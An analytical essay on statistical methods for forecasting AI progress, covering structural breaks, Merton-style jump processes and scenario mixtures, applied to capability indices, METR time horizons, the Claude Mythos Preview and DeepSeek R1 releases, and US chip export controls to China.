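*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) addresses this problem with a model that splits a series into segments, each with its own growth rate and noise. The model treats those values as draws from one wider distribution. Past segments show how much rates vary and how long a segment tends to last. To forecast, the model allows for a new break in each future period and, if one occurs, draws a new rate from the wider distribution, so the rate can be one that has never occurred before. On American interest rates, it forecast better than a range of alternatives, including models without future breaks.

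AI forecasters have much less data. One break in four years suggests a rate of 0.25 breaks a year, but the 95% interval runs from 0.006 to more than one. Two past growth rates are also far too few to show how widely growth rates vary. Forecasters have to assume both the break rate and the spread of growth rates, perhaps with help from other technologies, and should show how the forecast changes under different assumptions. Even a rough guess is better than the single-bend forecast, which sets the chance of another break to zero.

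### Four objections

The most obvious objection is that Epoch AI chose the breakpoint after seeing the data. Searching thousands of dates makes it more likely that a bend will appear by chance. If April 2024 had been chosen in advance on theoretical grounds, the bend would be significant at the 5% level once n ln(RSS of the straight line / RSS of the bent line) exceeded about 3.8. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) calculated how far a search raises that threshold, which is about 9 for a search as wide as Epoch AI's. The published AIC scores imply a value of about 9.2, so the bend only just passes, and Andrews's thresholds are only a rough guide for 17 points on a rising trend.

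Later data are a better test of whether the rate changed, because nobody could have used them to choose the date of the change. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the ECI record rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. That rise alone favours the fast rate over the old one by only 2 to 1. By November the record had reached 174, a gain of 19 points in eleven months, and the ratio was about 400 to 1, so the old rate is no longer plausible. Since 174 is at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date, a better question now is whether growth has sped up again.

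A second objection is that reasoning models arrived too late to have caused the acceleration, but a bend in April 2024 is compatible with a cause in September. The objection is that the first reasoning models came out five months after the fitted bend, and that ordinary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet lie on the steeper part of the line. However, Epoch AI required the two halves of its line to meet, so the line could not jump upwards. If progress did jump and then grew faster, a connected line has to bend before the jump to catch up with it. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and other models, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, also months before the first reasoning models.

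This doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause. Within the same few months, developers also began to spend more on reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering, and some of that work may have improved earlier models too. The cause affects the chance that growth switches back to the slower rate. If growth was fast because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a tiny share of their computing budgets, it should slow once that share is large. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

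The third objection is harder to dismiss. The ECI and the time horizon may have started rising faster at the same time because their tests changed in the same way. From 2024 on, benchmark designers produced many harder tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and models reached the longer ones at about the same time. If the harder tests separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, steady progress could look like an acceleration on both measures. The ECI's formula allows some tests to separate models more sharply than others, but assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. The straight line on WeirdML is what we would expect if the acceleration were an artefact, although it also fits a real acceleration limited to skills that developers train.

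The human completion times used to calculate time horizons could also be biased. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found almost the same doubling time but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If so, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time would be wrong.

Evidence from actual work is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That difference in growth is evidence about acceleration, whereas a constant gap would only lower the whole line without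 changing its slope. Four months is a short period and one company's internal work is a narrow sample, but a forecaster who cares about work rather than benchmarks should still give the fast rate less weight.

The last objection is that growth may be about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises and then flattens, to METR's record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. Its average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is unfair because METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, while the paper measures errors in minutes. Measured that way, the few longest horizons dominate the result. METR objects to sigmoids because their early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences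 in the data can produce very different ceilings.

New data have ruled out the simple sigmoid. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when record horizons were a little under two hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was a little under four hours. Eight months later, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower bound of 5.3 hours was above that ceiling.

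Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. This curve stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then falls behind, so the early 2026 measurements are a much weaker test of it. METR's January suite can't settle the question at horizons this long, but the ECI's rise from 162 to 174 between June and November is hard to reconcile with a plateau. Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a firm forecast. They argue more broadly that new breakthroughs have kept the exponential going and may stop coming. A regime-switching model should account for that argument in the probability of leaving the fast state.

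### Forecasts made while the rate was unclear

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls being unable to tell early in 2025 whether the faster trend would continue or fade, and often choosing numbers halfway between the two outcomes. Progress then followed the faster trend.

Suppose the time horizon was one hour in March 2025. By the end of 2026 it would be about 10 hours at the long-run doubling time on METR's old suite, and about 62 hours at the doubling time since 2024. If the two rates are equally likely, 25 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is a sensible single forecast because it is off by a factor of only 2.5 either way. But a narrow band around it would exclude both of the outcomes that the evidence supports.

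Cotra's January 2026 forecast, with its median of 24 hours and 80th percentile of 40, had this problem. The longest measured horizon was then the 4.8 hours of Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. METR's various doubling times turn that into very different results:

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old suite | 26 hours |
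| 131 days | Since 2023, new suite | 40 hours |
| 109 days | Since 2024, old suite | 62 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new suite | 110 hours |

METR released the new suite two weeks after the forecast, but even on the old suite, the trend since 2024 implied 62 hours, far above Cotra's 80th percentile. A forecaster who gave that trend a 30% chance and the long-run trend 70%, with a standard deviation of about 40% around each, would have had a median close to Cotra's and an 80th percentile above 50 hours. Cotra's median was a reasonable response to the ambiguity, but the forecast gave too little probability to high values. In a February post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours, close to what the fastest doubling time in the table implies.

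Panels were slower still. Todd took part in LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked forecasters about the 80% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times out of five. Most expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and by October considered that on track. The growth rate alone may not explain the panel's error, since an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, also appeared in April.

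On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026. This was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Todd attributes such errors partly to reading scores on the wrong scale. While scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expected equal steps in percentage points would have guessed too low even if they had known the growth rate.

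## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: modelling a surprise release as a jump

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected partners to use in securing their own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model included a new chart, in which the company's earlier best models gained capability along an almost straight line and Mythos Preview was well above it. A forecast can represent a result like this as a step added to the old trend, and the standard way to model such steps is a jump process. But whether Mythos Preview was a step at all depends on which trend line you compare it with.

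### How far above trend it was

The chart uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, whose author admits completely failing to anticipate the jump, reads the scores off the chart: about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and about 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, two months would bring 2.6 points, so about 5.4 of the 8 points were a surprise. A comment under that piece quotes a similar figure from the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, where Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, equivalent to five months of progress. The error bars are large because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to test the model properly.

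The lead was bigger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding weaknesses is less convincing. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. In curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, the model found one minor flaw.

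METR estimated that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is not clear evidence of a jump. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours in November 2025 with METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days gives 10 and 14 hours at the announcement date, both inside the interval. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also explains that most reasonable changes to the calculation would lower recent estimates of the 50% horizon.

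Several people tried to predict METR's result before it was published. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected around 40 hours. A commenter on LessWrong's page for the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used another user's estimate of a 5.7-fold increase, which implies 68 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, but it assumed that the time horizon had doubled 2.9 times in two months because Anthropic's steepest fitted slope was 4.3 times the old one. Under the rough rule that the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, a gain of 8 points gives 36 hours instead.

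On the public ECI, the model hardly stands out. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, which was probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend for that week is 159.6, with a 90% interval from 156.7 to 164.2.

| Measure | On-trend value | Mythos Preview | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI | about 155 | about 161 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | – | – | 7 months (3 to 13) |
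| Public ECI, outside estimate | 159.6 | at most about 161 | about 1 month |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 10 to 14 hours | at least 16 hours | unclear |

Todd suspected that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks. A reader pointed out that the outside estimate is just a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so the choice of benchmarks can't explain much of the disagreement. But Anthropic's line runs through its own models, while Epoch AI's runs through the best models from any company. On the public index, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the frontier line when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was 2.2 below. If Mythos Preview was 1.4 above, Anthropic gained 5.7 points relative to the frontier between November and April, and three quarters of that was catching up.

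### What the slope ratio measures

To test for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its record-setting models, placing the bend at each of the three previous releases in turn. It then divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. The ratio ranges from 1.86 to about 4.3. With the bend at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

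These numbers look like competing estimates of a new growth rate, but a one-off step would produce a similar range. Suppose that growth continues at the old rate b and that the new model adds a single jump of J points. If it comes out a time g after the breakpoint, then

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b × g)

The ratio depends heavily on how recently the previous model came out. With J = 5.4 and b = 15.5, it is 1.9 measured from Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, and 3.1 measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier. If Anthropic had waited a year after Opus 4.6, the same jump would have given 1.35. The published ratio of 4.3 is higher than 3.1 because a slope of 67.4 implies a gain of 11 points in two months instead of 8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes a mismatch of this kind and suggests that the scores read off the chart may be wrong.

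Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether future models would continue the steeper trend. It also tried to rule out the most worrying cause, that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The people who made the advances told the company that earlier models had contributed little. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview itself made them about four times as productive, but any effect would show up only in later models.

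### The jump process

Robert Merton, an economist, faced a similar problem with share prices, which move a little all the time and occasionally leap on important news. *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) adds random jumps to the usual model of small continuous movements. For a capability index the equation is

y(t) = y(0) + μt + σW(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

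The smooth drift μ is what the index gains per year without jumps. The term σW(t) is ordinary noise, with an average of zero and a variance of σ²t. N is the number of jumps up to time t. Jumps arrive independently at a constant hazard rate λ, so N follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N = n) = e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!

Each jump J has a random size with mean m and standard deviation s. Merton worked with the logarithm of the price, as forecasters work with the logarithm of the time horizon.

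The noise in Merton's model accumulates, so a weak quarter leaves the index lower from then on unless a strong one makes up for it. The scatter around a plain trend line comes from measurement, and each error affects only one reading. A careful forecast includes both, adding the measurement variance once at the end.

To find the mean and variance, first suppose that you know there will be exactly n jumps. Together they add nm points on average, with a variance of ns². But n is itself random, and a Poisson variable has the same mean and variance, here λt. Averaging over n gives

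mean of y(t) = y(0) + (μ + λm)t

variance of y(t) = σ²t + λt s² + λt m²

The first part of the variance is ordinary noise. The second comes from not knowing how big each jump will be, and the third from not knowing how many there will be. The third remains even if every jump is the same size.

Suppose an index gains 15 points a year on average, with σ = 2 and, purely for illustration, one jump every two years (λ = 0.5) with a mean size of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The jumps contribute 0.5 × 6 = 3 of the 15 points, so the smooth drift must be 12. Forecasters can easily count jumps twice by fitting a slope to data that already contain them and then adding jumps on top. Merton subtracts the jumps' average effect from the drift for the same reason.

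Over two years the ordinary noise has a variance of 4 × 2 = 8, and the jumps add 0.5 × 2 × (36 + 4) = 40. The standard deviation rises from 2.8 points to 6.9, while the mean stays at 30. The distribution also becomes skewed towards larger gains. There is a 37% chance of no jump, in which case the expected gain is 24 points. The chance of finishing at least 12 points above the mean is about 6%, compared with about 0.6% for at least 12 points below it. A symmetrical band with the right width would misstate both risks, so it's better to simulate the process or add up the cases for n = 0, 1, 2, ... jumps.

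### One jump says little about the next

λ, the yearly rate of jumps, is the difficult number to choose. If a forecaster has two years of data with exactly one jump in them, the probability of that data is 2λe^(−2λ). This is highest at λ = 0.5, but rates of 0.2 and 1.0 a year each make the data about 73% as likely. The 95% interval for λ runs from 0.013 to 2.8 a year, or from about one jump in eighty years to nearly three every year.

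The forecast therefore depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose two forecasters each use a gamma distribution for the yearly rate of jumps, the usual choice for Poisson counts. One starts out expecting 0.1 jumps a year, with as much confidence as five years of data would justify, and the other expects 2 a year, with one year's worth of confidence. After seeing one jump in the same two years, the first expects 0.2 a year and the second expects 1. Their chances of at least one more jump in the coming year are 18% and 58%. Forecasters can't use rates from older technologies to choose between these starting beliefs, because those rates count only jumps worth ten years of progress or more.

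One large jump also isn't enough to estimate both how often jumps happen and how large they tend to be. Suppose that sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small jumps are more common than large ones, and that one jump of more than 5 points occurs in two years. If the average jump is 6 points, about 43% of jumps exceed 5, and the best estimate is about 1.2 jumps a year. If the average is 2 points, only 8% exceed 5, so there should be about six jumps a year, most of them too small to distinguish from noise. The two assumptions lead to quite different forecasts, though both are consistent with the one observed jump.

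Selection also inflates the estimated rate of jumps. People started fitting jumps in April 2026 because one had just happened, so their samples ended with a jump. Including the following months in the sample reduces this bias. It also helps to decide in advance which index to use and how many points above trend count as a jump, since April's release qualifies as a jump on Anthropic's index but not on the public one.

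### Why smooth research produces steps

Research can advance steadily while the published record rises in steps. Suppose a company's research gains 15 points a year at a constant rate, and the company releases a model every four months. The record stays flat for four months and then rises by 5 points. If one release slips to six months, the next step is 7.5 points, even though the pace of research hasn't changed. Only the part of a step that exceeds the old growth rate multiplied by the time since the previous release should count as a jump.

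Training runs also make progress uneven, because a company can't make a model slightly larger every week. It chooses a size, trains for weeks or months and gets the whole benefit at once. Todd points out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A commenter on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* argued that a step in size and training compute should put a model off the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that the training took about 10²⁷ operations. The article notes that this is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts, so the run may have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the field.

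The date of a jump is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and only 19 days after it released Opus 4.6, so the jump was earlier and steeper inside the company. It was probably also smaller there, since Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity and that the version partners received in April was much stronger. Anthropic's first generally available model at that level, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June and scored 162.5 on the public ECI, when the trend was at 162.0. A straight-line forecast made in March would therefore have accurately predicted how good the best generally available model would be in June.

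When a company that has been behind catches up, its own best score rises a lot, but the world record rises only a little. If several companies are at nearly the same level, a record set by any one of them won't last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April, matching the outside estimate for Mythos Preview 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The sizes of jumps at the frontier therefore depend partly on how far apart the leading companies are, and a jump rate estimated from one company's models will be too high for the frontier as a whole.

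### Permanent jumps and progress brought forward

In Merton's model every jump is a permanent level shift. Progress brought forward is only a temporary deviation. If a company spends next year's training budget now, the index rises early and then stays flat until the trend catches up. With a lead of 5.8 points and a trend of 13.6 points a year, that takes about five months, so a forecast for the end of the following year shouldn't change.

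A small addition to the model covers both cases. Let the effect of a jump that arrives at time τ fade at a rate κ:

effect at time t = J × e^(−κ(t − τ))

With κ = 0 the jump is permanent. With a positive κ the variance from jumps stops growing and settles at

λ(m² + s²) / (2κ)

In the earlier example, permanent jumps added a variance of 40 over two years. If half of each jump fades every four months, κ is about 2.1 a year and the variance from jumps is only 4.8. Halving the arrival rate would have reduced it from 40 to 20. For a forecast two years ahead, whether jumps last can therefore matter more than how often they come. (The smooth drift also has to change, because fading jumps no longer add to long-run growth.)

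Later models are the only real test. The first came just nine days after the announcement. Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old AECI line, in effect on trend. That rules out a gain that had already spread to all of Anthropic's models, but it says little about whether the jump was permanent. Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller and cheaper class, and Anthropic had presumably done most of the work on it before anyone could use what it had learned from Mythos Preview. On the public index, it scored 155.9 in Epoch AI's September data, 3.9 points below the frontier line. (Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* now gives 157, because Epoch AI refits all scores as new results come in. Shifts of a point are routine and are another reason to distrust small jumps.)

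Better evidence was available by the end of July, when Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5, from June, an AECI of 161.3 and Claude Opus 5, from July, 162.1. Opus 4.8 had been on trend in May, so Opus 5 was the first model of its class above the line. The leads below assume that the old line stood at about 155.2 on the day of the announcement and kept rising by 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Old line | Lead |
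|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 161 | 155.2 | 5.8 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.6 | 3.7 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 159.2 | 2.9 |

The lead roughly halved in three and a half months, which looks like progress brought forward. But the evidence is weak, because the 95% intervals extend about 4 points either side and Anthropic refits the scale for each report. A permanent jump would put Opus 5 at about 165, inside its interval of 158.0 to 167.3. A lasting change in slope fits worse, because even the lower of the two fitted rates, 28.8 points a year, would have put the index at about 169.5 by then, above that interval. Anthropic also saw no sign of a further acceleration, although METR later estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical pace.

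The gain in cybersecurity spread to other models within months. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for each of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55, and in May Anthropic reported 5.02 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 reached 9.62 in July without deliberate training in cybersecurity. An ordinary release therefore caught up in three and a half months, near the lower end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview's lead.

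The public frontier didn't keep a lead either. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line in April, and Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it in June. Both models helped determine the line, so they were bound to be fairly close to it. But no model in the data beat Fable 5 over the next two months, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below trend. The best score Epoch AI lists has since risen to 173, about 3 points above the 169.9 that the line reaches at the end of the year. This is a slightly better candidate for a jump in the world frontier than Mythos Preview was, but it is inside the 90% interval, and forecasters will need several more releases to know whether the lead lasts.

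### DeepSeek R1, a jump in the Chinese series

An earlier surprise has a much longer record to test. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used in AI, lost 17% of its market value in one day, almost $600 billion. Investors worried that demand for expensive chips might fall if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply.

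R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, below both the frontier trend line, which was at 142.3, and OpenAI's o1, which had reached 142.7 a month earlier. This put R1 between two and three months behind the frontier in capability.

R1 was far ahead of other Chinese models. In Epoch AI's data, five models set successive Chinese records between November 2023 and December 2024: Yi-34B, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. A straight line through their scores rises by 13.8 points a year and is within 0.4 points of each. R1 scored 5.7 points above the line's value of 134.0 for its release date, almost exactly the lead that Mythos Preview later had on Anthropic's index. R1 also scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which had come out only 25 days earlier. A slope ratio for that pair would be about 7, much higher than any Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview.

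Extending the old line shows what happened to the lead.

| Best Chinese model so far | Date | ECI | Old line | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.0 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 138.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 141.0 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 145.9 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 148.1 | 0.2 |
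| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 150.7 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.5 | 2.8 |

Within a year, Chinese models were back on the line they had followed before R1. The match is this close partly by luck, because errors in the individual scores make a line through five scores uncertain by a few points this far ahead. But a permanent jump would have put the best Chinese model at almost 154 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.5 scored well below that. R1 therefore looks like progress that arrived about five months early.

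The cause was also visible in advance. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, and the same kind of training had advanced the frontier four months earlier. Someone who expected Chinese companies to copy it could have forecast a step of about the right size, with only the date uncertain. A constant hazard rate would not have reflected this, as with the first intercontinental missile, because the chance of a jump rises once a rival has shown that a method works.

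Investors may still have been right to react, since R1 changed what people believed about costs and about how closely Chinese companies could follow. R1 should count as a jump with a short half-life in a forecast of the best Chinese model, but it shouldn't count at all in a forecast of the world frontier, where including it because it was famous would make λ too high.

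## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026: weighting named policy outcomes

Chinese companies train most of their AI models on American chips, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Since 2022 the US government has decided which of those chips they may buy, so a forecast of Chinese AI has to account for government decisions as well as trends. Forecasters can usually list the main outcomes of such a decision in advance: the government allows a chip, allows it up to a limit, or bans it. A scenario mixture suits this problem because the forecaster names each outcome and assigns it a probability, which can't be read off a trend line.

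### Four years of rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the data links and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the test for data links with limits on processing power, so these chips needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory.

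The early controls lowered the quality of China's chips, but China still imported many. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China in 2024, mostly weakened versions. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year.

Reversals began in 2025. In January, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had also stopped sales of the H20 to China in April by requiring a licence, but in July it agreed to grant licences. By October, Chinese regulators had banned companies from buying the H20 and another weakened chip, the RTX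 Pro 6000D.

In late 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded the current Blackwell chips. The H200 is still very useful. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips in December 2025. In January 2026, BIS began to review applications individually. It limited exports to half the volume sold to American customers. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing did not allow large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

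In November 2026 the US tightened its export controls again to cover remote access (BIS, 2026), because Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had abandoned it.

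Nvidia went further than the rule required. On 17 November it told investors, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told server makers to stop deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, possibly only until it worked out how to comply.

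### The mathematics of a mixture

Let x be the number of H200s that China imports in a year. A scenario mixture has the density

f(x) = Σ wₖ fₖ(x)

where fₖ is the distribution of x if scenario k happens, and wₖ is the probability of that scenario. The scenarios must not overlap, and the weights must add up to 1. If scenario k has mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the whole forecast has

mean μ = Σ wₖ μₖ

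variance = Σ wₖ σₖ² + Σ wₖ (μₖ − μ)²

The first sum in the variance is the uncertainty within scenarios, which would remain even if forecasters knew the policy. The second is the uncertainty between scenarios, which comes from not knowing the policy.

Erich Grunewald, who studies the chip trade and smuggling, published a forecast of this type for 2026 in The Substrate. Grunewald gave a 70% chance to imports of 890,000 H200s, the most the US limit would allow. The forecast spread another 20% evenly from zero to 2.3 million and put the last 10% on imports near zero. The table uses zero for "near zero" and gives the variance in billions of squared chips.

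| Scenario | Weight | Mean | Variance within | Variance between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the cap | 70% | 890,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2.3 million | 20% | 1,150,000 | 88 | 18 |
| Near zero | 10% | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Whole forecast | 100% | 853,000 | 88 | 91 |

The total variance is about 180 billion, so the standard deviation is 424,000 chips. Roughly half of the variance is between scenarios, and most of that comes from the near-zero scenario, despite its weight of only 10%.

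The forecast puts most of the probability at the cap or near zero, and only 6% between 100,000 and 800,000 chips. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, runs from 6,000 to 1.7 million chips, and most readers would wrongly infer from it that 500,000 is a fairly likely result. No single interval, however wide, can show that the probability is split this way. A company deciding whether to build a data centre in China needs to know about the split, because it will probably have either plenty of chips or almost none.

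### What arrived, and how the forecast scored

H200 deliveries to China started late. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reports that the first chips shipped in the quarter to 26 July and brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China.

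Converting these sums into a number of chips requires assuming a price. IFP cites reports of $40,000 to $55,000 for a single H200 in May 2025, but Nvidia probably charges less for large orders. At $25,000 to $55,000 per chip, the sales amount to between 44,000 and 132,000 chips. That is consistent with Reuters' report that several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

But Reuters also reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Even at $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than four times the sales Nvidia reported. Most of them can't be in Nvidia's figures for China, unless Reuters' two sources were badly wrong about the number.

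The forecast's score depends on whether the H200s warehoused in Hong Kong count as having reached China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so by that definition around 700,000 H200s may have arrived, not far below the cap. A forecast of Chinese computing power should exclude warehoused chips, which leaves roughly 100,000. Beijing could still release the stockpile before the end of December, so any score is provisional.

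If the final number is 100,000, Grunewald's mean was more than eight times too high. The forecast had still given an 11.7% chance to imports of 200,000 or fewer, with 10 percentage points from the near-zero scenario and 1.7 from the even spread.

A common way to score a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x chips or fewer, and H(x) is 0 below the actual number and 1 at or above it. Lower scores are better, and the score of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

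| Forecast | Chance of 200,000 or fewer | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's mixture | 11.7% | 589,000 |
| Its mean, as a single number | 0% | 753,000 |
| Bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation | 6% | 526,000 |

The mixture scored better than its own mean, as it should. An ordinary bell curve scored better still, even though it gave the actual range only half as much probability as the mixture did and gave 2% to negative imports. This is because the CRPS also penalises distance from the outcome, and the mixture had put 70% of its probability on a number that was 790,000 too high. Lumps of probability improve the score when they are in the right places, but a big lump in the wrong place scores worse than a vague forecast.

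The more serious problem was a missing scenario. Three limits apply at once:

imports = min(what Washington permits, what Beijing permits, what companies want)

Grunewald's main scenario has the number of chips set by the US cap, but it was actually set by a small Chinese quota. If the forecast had moved 20 percentage points of probability from the US cap scenario to a Chinese quota of anywhere up to 200,000 chips, the chance of 200,000 or fewer would have risen to 32% and the mean would have fallen to 695,000. A forecaster could have included such a scenario because Beijing had already banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

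Grunewald's main scenario would also have been better as a distribution than as a single value, since nobody expected exactly 890,000 chips. A standard deviation of 100,000 around the cap barely changes the overall variance, but it makes an outcome of 700,000 about six times as probable.

### Nine scenarios without weights

IFP published its report in October 2025, when the US government was considering exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300. IFP calculated how much new AI computing power American companies would acquire in 2026 for every unit Chinese companies acquired.

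| Policy and Chinese purchases | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, with smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A exports, conservative | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30A exports, baseline | 2.4 | 1.7 |
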